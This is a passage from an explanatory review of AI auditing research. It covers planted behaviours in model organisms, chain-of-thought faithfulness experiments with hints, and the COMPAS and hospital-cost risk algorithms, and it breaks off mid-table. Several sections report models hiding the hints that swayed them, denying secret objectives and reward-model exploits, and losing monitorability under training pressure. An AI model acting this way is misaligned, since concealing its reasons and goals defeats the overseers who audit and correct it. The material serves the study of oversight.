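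An automated investigator with this information identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models, and identified specific details over 30 times better. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model's activity shifted towards that subject even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the trace, but the model then sometimes learned its planted aim less well.

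Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 small models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a stronger habit would be easier to detect however it was trained.

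The models still differed greatly in how easily tools could read them. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. When Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into a model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, the quirk was usually harder for the oracle to detect. Quirks were also harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's responses. The oracle led to the right answer in 16.3% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to find.

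Most successful detections required the original model for comparison. An auditor of a newly released system may not have one, so the detection rates in these experiments could be higher than that auditor would achieve, even for planted quirks.

Zhong and colleagues use the artificial simplicity of their models as an argument. If most tools fail on a short rule about labelled fields, they reason, those tools are unlikely to succeed on the vaguer aims of a real system. That argument requires the planted models to be easier in every relevant way, and a study from October 2026 gives a reason to doubt it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that narrow training can damage a model and so make some tools less effective. ("Model organism" is the field's name for a model with a deliberately planted behaviour.)

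Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 of the Pando models, all from the car-buying task without explanations. On a test of ordinary conversation, these models scored 86% as high as the original Gemma model. Their step-by-step reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. Some had learned to answer yes or no so rigidly that they gave no reason when asked for one, which handicapped any investigator who relied on questioning.

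The researchers then retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method that teaches a model to prefer one response to another. This restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most, and changes in the models' general quality accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much the lens's accuracy changed. The lens's poor result in Pando may therefore partly reflect damaged models. Wang and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, and they do not report a similar link for sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing.

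A model trained to have a planted objective may also lack a stable aim to find. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and found that narrowly trained ones often contradicted themselves, while leading commercial models scored highly for consistency. Researchers usually measure how often a model with a planted objective misbehaves, but that rate doesn't show whether the model has a steady aim or its answers vary at random. If the training produced only an inconsistent tendency, it might be correct to find no goal inside the model.

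In an experiment closer to a real concern, Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with one of three planted biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more often in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They trained the models only on the final answers, so any reasoning the models wrote before answering came from their earlier training.

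An automated auditor investigated 163 of these models. It recovered the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but one of them, the honesty direction, made it worse at finding the age bias.

More realistic models were easier to audit in some cases and harder in others. One internal tool found more of the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that were better at conversation. So researchers can't correct a result from planted models for realism by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues both recommend checking how a planted model was trained before generalising from it. Szablewski and colleagues also recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways.

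When the auditor had no internal tools and could only question the models, it tended to do better with models whose reasoning openly used the planted bias. Wang and colleagues measured how often each model's reasoning did this when it gave a biased answer, and the rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the auditor's success.

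## Experiments on models' accounts of their own decisions

A language model can give fluent, plain-English reasons for refusing a loan without having used them to make the decision. Pando's models did this when their training taught them to give misleading explanations. The same problem can affect chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models generate before an answer, which researchers often treat as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought also described it as a way to make models interpretable.

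### People explaining their own choices

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe why they did something. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who had only heard about a situation often gave the same reasons as the people in it. They concluded that people tend to infer their reasons from shared ideas about what would make sense. Psychologists call a sincere but invented account confabulation.

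Others disputed how widely this conclusion applies. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out that position may have affected the shoppers only indirectly. A shopper who worked from left to right, and switched whenever the next pair seemed at least as good, would end up choosing a pair on the right even though they judged only by quality.

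Researchers have also compared the importance people say they give to each factor with the importance their choices reveal. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites some studies in which people's reports were accurate, with correlations of up to about 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match.

These studies suggest three separate questions to ask about a language model's stated reasons:

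- Is the report correct? Answering this requires an independent way to know what affected the decision.
- Does the report come from access to the model's own workings? If an outsider could have guessed the same reasons, a correct report does not show that it does.
- Would the report stay correct under pressure? A model might describe its criteria accurately until its instructions or training favour hiding them.

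### The hint experiment

The most common test of correctness plants a cause in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to that answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

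Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They found that cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

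Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, as judged by another language model. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted little of this variation.

How often models acknowledged a hint varied widely with the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those that said the model had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation. If lending systems behave similarly, a model might disclose that it had seen a leaked credit file but leave out a colleague's remark that the applicant seemed unreliable.

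### Who reads the reasoning

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a model acknowledged a hint. Young's judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale words and accepted any match, gave 82.6%. For the professor hint, the judge gave 53.9% and the second procedure 97.3%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, therefore argues that a single percentage does not measure an objective property of a model.

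Young's judge scored DeepSeek-R1 as acknowledging 74.8% of hints, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had published. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference. But *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, also failed to reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures. When two models judged the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, the older one, Claude 3 Opus, gave a much lower acknowledgement rate than Claude Opus 4.8, and its rate was close to the published one.

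A refused applicant would normally see only the final answer, where models mentioned the hint less often than in their chains of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

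### Newer models and less obvious cues

Anthropic wrote in its documentation for several models released in 2025 that hint tests were no longer informative because newer models rarely followed the hints. The Redwood post reports tests of thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, all of which still sometimes followed incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed them most often, and they rarely mentioned doing so. However, developers of the newest closed models release only a summary of the reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been mentioned in the full reasoning.

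All thirty models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes reached the correct answer without using the hint. Excluding questions where this could happen left a median gap of 19 points. Tests that use only incorrect hints, as Young's did, may therefore overstate how often models acknowledge correct ones.

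Real systems also receive information less directly than through a sentence in the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues about a person's preferences. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clues indicated that the person was liberal or conservative. Each clue appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, such as the results of an email search. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history.

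The researchers counted how often the models' reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. For every model, this was less common when the clue came through a tool, and also when the model had to infer the preference. The share of all answers that followed the preference without acknowledgement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came from a tool. If a lender's model reads bank statements and emails through tools, that information therefore seems less likely to appear in its stated reasons.

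Asking models to disclose more did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and say how it had shaped the answer. The gap between the two routes narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about clues in the user's message.

### Whether leaving out a cue makes an account false

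*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A language model performs many computations in parallel, and a written explanation has to select and compress them. The version published in 2026 reports that many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness tests, including more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints more often when given a larger budget for their responses, as much as 90% of the time in some settings.

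The same paper found that a hint can change an answer through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to focus on arguments for option B, and those arguments might then lead it to choose B. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that such reasoning is often more than a justification after the fact. On this view, the arguments help produce the answer, much as the shoppers' judgements of quality may have helped lead them to choose the right-hand stockings.

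This objection refutes the claim that every omission is a fabrication. It does not help an auditor find out whether a lender's model used postcode, because a true account could leave postcode out.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offered a different defence of chain of thought in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It treated the text as the model's working notes rather than as an admission of what influenced its answer. METR reasoned that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything, but has to work through a complicated one in writing.

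METR's researchers gave three models mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten previous attempts, this time with a clue to the answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, and others hid it in a calculation or a puzzle. The researchers checked which of these calculations and puzzles the model could not solve without writing out its reasoning.

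In 21,272 runs with these harder clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard was looser than the one in the hint experiments, because a model could pass by showing the calculation without saying where it came from. When the standard required models to mention the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even with hard clues.

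METR also asked a second language model to judge from the reasoning whether the first had used a clue. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue. It did almost as well with simple clues, perhaps because a model that has not solved a hard problem has trouble writing a convincing solution. To get enough data, the researchers had prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made the models more likely to disclose them.

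Dhoot (2026), in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, repeated a related experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 newer models. A simple hint gave the answer directly, while a complex one might tell the model to number the alphabet from A = 0 and choose the letter for (X + D) mod 4. That is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, so the answer is C. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. With complex hints, this difference was no more than 5 points for any model.

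Models differ in what they have to write down. Dhoot found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without written steps, while most of the other models could not. The protection may therefore shrink as models can do more without writing.

A chain of thought is also weakest as evidence of the criteria that a lender's auditor is likely to worry about. A model needs no more step-by-step reasoning to mark an applicant down for her postcode than to follow the professor's suggestion. Its chain of thought may therefore be good evidence of an elaborate plan to deceive the auditor and still not reveal a simple prejudice.

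### A correct sum and the wrong method

Anthropic's addition study shows how a false account can survive every test of a model's outputs. Claude claimed to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it had used one path to estimate the sum and another to find the last digit. If the first path placed the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gave 5, the answer had to be 95, which is also the result of carrying the 1.

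Carrying the 1 also gives 95, and it works for every other sum, so someone who believed Claude's account could predict its answers whenever it added correctly. Changing the numbers, as a hint experiment changes a question, would not reveal that the account was wrong. The researchers could detect this only because they had white-box access.

Most people would also have given the same account of Claude's method as Claude did. Nisbett and Wilson would expect this from someone who infers a method from common knowledge. This single case doesn't show how often models misdescribe their methods.

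### Asking models for weights that researchers know

A lender would usually want to know how much weight its model gives each fact about an applicant. Plunkett and colleagues planted such weights in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and asked the models to report them.

They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats, and other characters chose between loans or refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each one. The character chose whichever option had the higher total of

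*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅,

where *w* is the weight of an attribute and *a* is the option's value on it, adjusted to a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for floor area and −80 for ceiling height, and two flats differ only in these attributes. The first, with values of 0.9 and 0.8, scores 54 − 64 = −10. The second, with values of 0.4 and 0.1, scores 24 − 8 = 16, so Macbeth chooses the smaller flat with the lower ceiling. The researchers made the weights random because few people would guess such a choice.

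The researchers trained each model on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all, without showing it the planted weights. They then had it make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimates had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the planted weights, so the models had learned rules close but not identical to the planted ones.

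Next, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a character's decision and to report only the weights. They did this in separate conversations so that the model could not infer its weights by looking back at its choices. They compared the reports with the weights the model had learned, not the ones they had tried to teach it.

In a second experiment, they trained the models to report weights by showing each model the planted weights for half the characters. They tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. In a third, they added 100 new characters without planting any preferences for them, so the models had to rely on existing associations to decide, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would buy.

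| Reported weights compared with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reports from the original models without the preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted preferences, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
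| Unplanted preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models' reports were therefore partly correct. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. After training, the models came close to the best human result of about 0.80. An auditor who relied on such reports would still get some weights badly wrong.

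The evidence that the models had access to their own workings is weaker. The original models' near-zero correlations rule out common sense as an explanation for the reports of planted preferences. It is harder to rule out for the unplanted preferences, because an outsider might guess what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. Plunkett and colleagues also say they do not know whether the models introspected. Training a model to choose as Macbeth would might also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes, even if the description does not draw on the process that makes the choices.

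The comparison also assumes that a weighted sum describes how the models choose. If a model used another method that gave similar results, its reported weights could match the estimates and still misdescribe the method, as Claude's account of addition did. The models also had no reason to hide their preferences, so the experiment did not test whether their reports would remain accurate if they had one.

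### Training a model to admit a secret instruction

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a second task that they told it to keep secret. In one case, it had to arrange group travel while booking only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. When the researchers later asked whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied having one.

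They then trained the model on 385 school-level questions unrelated to secret tasks. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The model learned to give both answers and to say truthfully after each whether it had been right.

This training carried over to the secret tasks. The F1 score for detecting hidden objectives rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 means the model reported every hidden objective and never reported one it did not have. The model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, compared with none before. It still pursued the secret objectives as successfully as it had before the training.

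The improvement depended on how the model was trained. When the researchers wrote the false answers into the conversation and trained the model only to admit them, not to produce them, it revealed no details in any of the four tasks. Training it to give correct verdicts that contradicted what it believed also removed most of the benefit. Asking the model whether it had caused harm worked less well than asking directly about a hidden objective. When the researchers supplied an innocent cover story, the model revealed fewer details in one of the four tasks.

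The training also reduced how often the model followed the system's operator over a user when their instructions conflicted, from 72% of the time to 61%. Because the instruction to keep the secret came from the operator, some of the confessions may reflect this change. Li and colleagues think it probably contributed but was not the main cause.

A more basic limit is that the model's instructions stated the secret objective. Because the model could reread them, the experiment tested whether it was willing to disclose the objective, not whether it had access to its own workings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to objectives a model acquires in training, which it might pursue without being able to describe them.

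### Training a reviewer inside the model

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with an objective acquired in training. The model, a public copy of one by Marks and colleagues, seeks high scores from reward models and denies doing so. It exploits invented quirks of the reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that put population figures in brackets.

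The researchers added a small set of weights that they switched on only after the model had answered. They trained these weights to make the model review its answer candidly, using examples of faults such as flattery and overconfidence. None of the examples contained the invented quirks.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses flagged | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the extra weights | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
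| The original Llama 3.3 70B, which had never learned the quirks | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The comparison with the original Llama is a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test with outsiders. Llama read the same responses but missed more than half of the exploits, so the trained reviewer had relevant information that the text alone did not supply. However, the trained model may have recalled the quirks from training and recognised them in its own answer, without any record of why it wrote that answer. Some of its reviews cited a fictional Oxford study of the quirks by name, which is consistent with this explanation.

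In another experiment, Dietz and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from surface cues by swapping the instructions that accompanied each response so that the two no longer matched. The swap lowered a reviewer's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points when it reviewed its own model's responses, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on another model's responses and reviewed that model instead. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge, though they call the estimate approximate. On this estimate, the reviewer relied about as much on surface cues as on knowledge of its own reasoning.

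The reviewer detected invented statistics very poorly unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a figure without internally representing it as false, in which case it has no hidden knowledge to report. In some other cases, the reviewer correctly described an exploit in its written review but judged it acceptable.

An automated attacker that directly targeted the reviewer also got it to approve harmful content, after about four attempts on average. For one Qwen model, adding a sentence saying that someone was trying to manipulate it stopped all of the next 50 attempts. None of the five wordings the researchers tried protected a Gemma model.

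### Pressure from training

Training can teach a model to leave out its real reasons. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Developers can also deliberately train models to give false reports, as with the AuditBench models, which were trained to deny their planted behaviours.

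Less direct pressure on chains of thought may do less damage. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during some of its reinforcement learning, and presented evidence that this had not made them less useful for monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

Dhoot found that models often described how they had used a hint even when they could have used it without mentioning it, but warned that they could stop doing this if developers trained them against a monitor. A lender could unintentionally create similar pressure, for example by rewarding its model whenever customers accepted the model's reasons for refusing them a loan.

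## Reconstructions of systems in use

Researchers who plant a rule in a model can check an explanation against that rule. Investigators of systems already used by courts, hospitals or city governments rarely have a known rule to check against, and must work with whatever access they can get. Journalists and academics have still reconstructed parts of several systems. In the best-known case, a risk score used in American courts, two groups reached opposite conclusions from much the same data.

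### Scores from a public-records request

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant. A questionnaire collects 137 items from the defendant's answers and criminal record. The software uses some of these to calculate raw risk scores, then converts each raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores from a local population.

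Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the general score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. When Northpointe tested the score in 2009, it counted arrests that led to a charge, which are a stand-in for crime.

The news organisation ProPublica used a public-records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (ProPublica, 2016) reports that its reporters limited the analysis to the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They estimated that about 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters never saw the calculation. Northpointe told them that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but withheld the details as proprietary, according to ProPublica's *Machine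 Bias* (2016).

ProPublica first compared the scores with later arrests. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias and argued that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's figures give this some support, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended.

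Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a mistake in the two-year data. ProPublica had kept some rearrested people who had been scored too recently for two years of follow-up, but excluded comparable people who had not been rearrested. This inflated the reoffending rates among high scorers but did not affect the error rates ProPublica had emphasised.

Unequal error rates are not enough to identify the rule behind a score, because they also depend on who is being scored. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model of lung cancer risk. If doctors screened everyone whose estimated risk was above 2%, they would miss 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28% of Asian people, 13% of white people and 10% of black people. The rates differ under the same cut-off because the groups' estimated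 risks are distributed differently.

ProPublica therefore fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to see whether race was associated with the score among otherwise similar people. It predicted whether someone scored above "low" from their race, sex, prior offences, type of charge, later arrests and age band (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45). The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.6.

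For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, the regression gives an 18% chance of a higher score. For an otherwise identical black man, it gives 26%, which is the 45% relative increase that ProPublica reported. If both men have five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, and the relative increase falls to 26%.

This regression is a surrogate model built from the facts ProPublica could find, which differed from the facts COMPAS used.

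### Rebuilding the formula from its lowest scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, had ProPublica's data, some extra probation records, and a formula from Northpointe's guide. The guide gives the raw score for violent reoffending as

−*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocation and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance.

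The guide does not disclose the weights *w*. The last three terms are subscales, each combining several questionnaire items. The general reoffending score has the same form, with different subscales.

Most of the questionnaire was missing from the public data. Rudin and colleagues could compute four of the 26 items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violent score. They had none of the 12 items on work and education, which feed both scores, and none of the 10 on substance abuse, which feed the general score.

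Published accounts disagree about how many inputs COMPAS uses to score risk. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), a study of a New Mexico jail, describes COMPAS as combining 137 questions to classify risk. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) had already objected to the same description, saying that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

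Rudin and colleagues found a way to study age despite the missing items. In the documented formula, only the two age terms can lower the score, and the subscales can only raise it. The lowest possible score at any age therefore belongs to someone whose first arrest is the current one and whose subscales are all at their minimum. For such a person, age and age at first arrest are equal, and the formula reduces to

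−(*w*₁ + *w*₂) × age.

If the formula is right, a plot of everyone's raw score against age should have a straight lower edge. The missing items do not matter as long as, for most ages, the data include someone who scored the minimum on every subscale.

The lower edge turned out to be curved. Rudin and colleagues fitted it with connected straight lines, using about 100 people with no known criminal history for each score. Their fitted lines give these values:

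| Age | Lowest general score | Lowest violent score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.30 | −2.29 |
| 30 | −1.86 | −3.21 |
| 40 | −2.28 | −3.75 |
| 50 | −2.58 | −4.17 |
| 60 | −2.79 | −4.43 |

The COMPAS violent score falls by 0.93 between the ages of 20 and 30, compared with 0.26 between 50 and 60. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS probably does not depend on age in the way its documentation describes.

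The method's weak point is its assumption that people with the lowest possible scores exist at most ages, which Rudin and colleagues could check fully for only one subscale. If hardly any 19-year-olds had the record needed for the minimum on the work and education subscale, the lowest scores at 19 would include some points from it, and the edge would rise at young ages even if the formula were linear in age. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that treats age linearly might still produce scores that curve with age.

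### How age can look like race

The shape of the age curve matters because ProPublica had to control for age to isolate the effect of race. Its regression treated everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age. On the reconstructed curve, the lowest general score is −1.64 at age 26 and −2.41 at age 44. Suppose scores depended only on this curve, and three-quarters of the black defendants in the band were 26 and the rest 44, with the proportions reversed for white defendants. Black defendants would average −1.83 and white defendants −2.22. A regression that controlled only for age band would attribute the 0.39 difference to race.

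Controlling for age with a straight line can fail in a similar way. If half the people in one group are 20 and half are 60, and everyone in another group is 40, both groups have an average age of 40 and a linear control treats them alike. But the curve gives the first group an average score of −2.05 and the second −2.28, and the regression would attribute the gap to group membership. In a 2018 preprint, Rudin and colleagues said that ProPublica had assumed a straight line. They corrected this in the published version and criticised the three age bands instead.

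These examples show that age alone can produce an apparent effect of race, but they don't show how much of ProPublica's 45% arose this way. Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data and also found a large coefficient for race. They argue that this coefficient is poor evidence about COMPAS, because race is correlated with age and criminal history, and because they could predict the scores almost as well without using race.

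To support this, they subtracted the age curve from each person's score and predicted the remainder with several methods. For the general score, including race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562, and that of their most accurate model from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion is less secure than the small differences suggest. If scores differed by a constant 0.22 between two groups of equal size, knowing a person's group would reduce an error of 0.573 only to about 0.562. For someone under 33, being four years younger changes the score by roughly 0.22 on the reconstructed curve. The improvement could also come from the missing questionnaire items, so it does not show that COMPAS uses race either. Answers to some of those items, such as how hard a person finds it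 to get a job above the minimum wage, may vary with race.

### Scores that seem too low

Criminal history also explained little of what remained after subtracting age. Rudin and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that their data had faults and that COMPAS relies heavily on the items they could not see. The people who operate COMPAS may also sometimes enter the wrong information.

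Rudin and colleagues found several people with long records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and received a 1 for violent risk. Under the documented formula, a long record should raise the score, and only age can lower it. But without the inputs or the exact formula, Rudin and colleagues could not tell whether these scores were mistakes.

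The 2018 preprint describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole after a confirmed error on his COMPAS form. He found the error afterwards but could not show that it had changed his score. An accurate list of the inputs would not have been enough, because he also needed to know how the formula used them.

### The developer's reply and a sealed copy of the formula

Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, published a reply to the reconstruction. They said that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a complete technical one, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the "informal description" was an equation. They took the remark about transforming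 variables as a sign that COMPAS may transform age, as they had conjectured.

Northpointe's reply also exposed that Rudin and colleagues had counted past charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared for criminal history. The weak link they first reported may therefore have come partly from their own data.

Northpointe said that every agency using its tools has full access to the risk variables and scoring process. The people being scored do not have this access. In Wisconsin, where the Loomis judgment permits courts to consider COMPAS at sentencing, reports to the court describe the method as proprietary.

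In a later lawsuit, *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Northpointe to produce the regression models for COMPAS's general and violent scores, along with the data it had used to build them. The plaintiffs had received life sentences for crimes they committed as children, and alleged that the parole board relied on COMPAS without knowing how it treated youth. One of them, convicted at 13, was 26 and had a high score for violent risk. According to the decision, Northpointe's earlier disclosures confirmed that age was an input but didn't show how much weight it carried.

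The plaintiffs' lawyers needed an expert to interpret these documents and chose Rudin. Northpointe objected that giving her access would "threaten [its] very existence". The court allowed it but barred her from revealing the contents and the parties from filing them publicly. Rudin, the person best placed to compare the reconstruction with the real formula, therefore cannot publish the result. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford* still lists the case as ongoing, and its summary ends with mediation in May 2023.

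The COMPAS formula remains secret, so nobody can publicly confirm either ProPublica's account or Rudin and colleagues'. Both accounts use the same data, which are consistent with more than one rule. The claims about how COMPAS uses race and criminal history depend on the formula, but ProPublica's finding about error rates and the evidence that the lowest scores vary nonlinearly with age do not.

### A hospital programme that predicted cost

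Investigators learned much more about a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its stated objective was to help patients with complex health needs, but the target it optimised was the cost of their care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied it using records from a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's scores and inputs, each patient's later costs, and medical data on how ill each patient was. They also knew what the algorithm had been trained to predict.

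These records let them test the same scores against two outcomes, cost and health. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm predicted cost well. But the black patients were considerably sicker. Among patients in the top 3% of scores, whom the hospital automatically considered for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The difference arose because access to care was unequal, so less money was spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients.

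Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated how the programme would change if equally ill patients had equal chances of selection. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. Black patients' share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People sometimes misread these figures as the proportion of all black patients who would receive help.

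Using the same inputs, the researchers also trained one model to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest scores under the first model and 26.7% under the second. This change was smaller than in the simulation, which used patients' actual illnesses instead of predictions. The algorithm's developer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among black patients at a given score by 84%.

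This experiment is unusually direct evidence that the choice of target caused the disparity, because the inputs stayed the same while the target changed. It does not show that the number of chronic conditions is the right target. Some conditions are more serious than others, and a model can count only those that a doctor has recorded. Coots and colleagues describe a similar problem in lung cancer screening, where some models predict who will get cancer and others predict how many years of life screening would save. The second target may give lower priority to black patients, because their life expectancy is lower for social reasons, even though it sounds closer to the purpose of screening.

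### Why one patient's explanation would not have revealed it

Suppose a hospital predicts each patient's cost for next year as $1,000 for each chronic condition plus half of last year's spending, and offers extra care to patients whose predicted cost is at least $10,000. The average patient has two conditions and spent $4,000 last year, so the average predicted cost is $4,000. SHAP splits the difference between a patient's predicted cost and this average across the two inputs.

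| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
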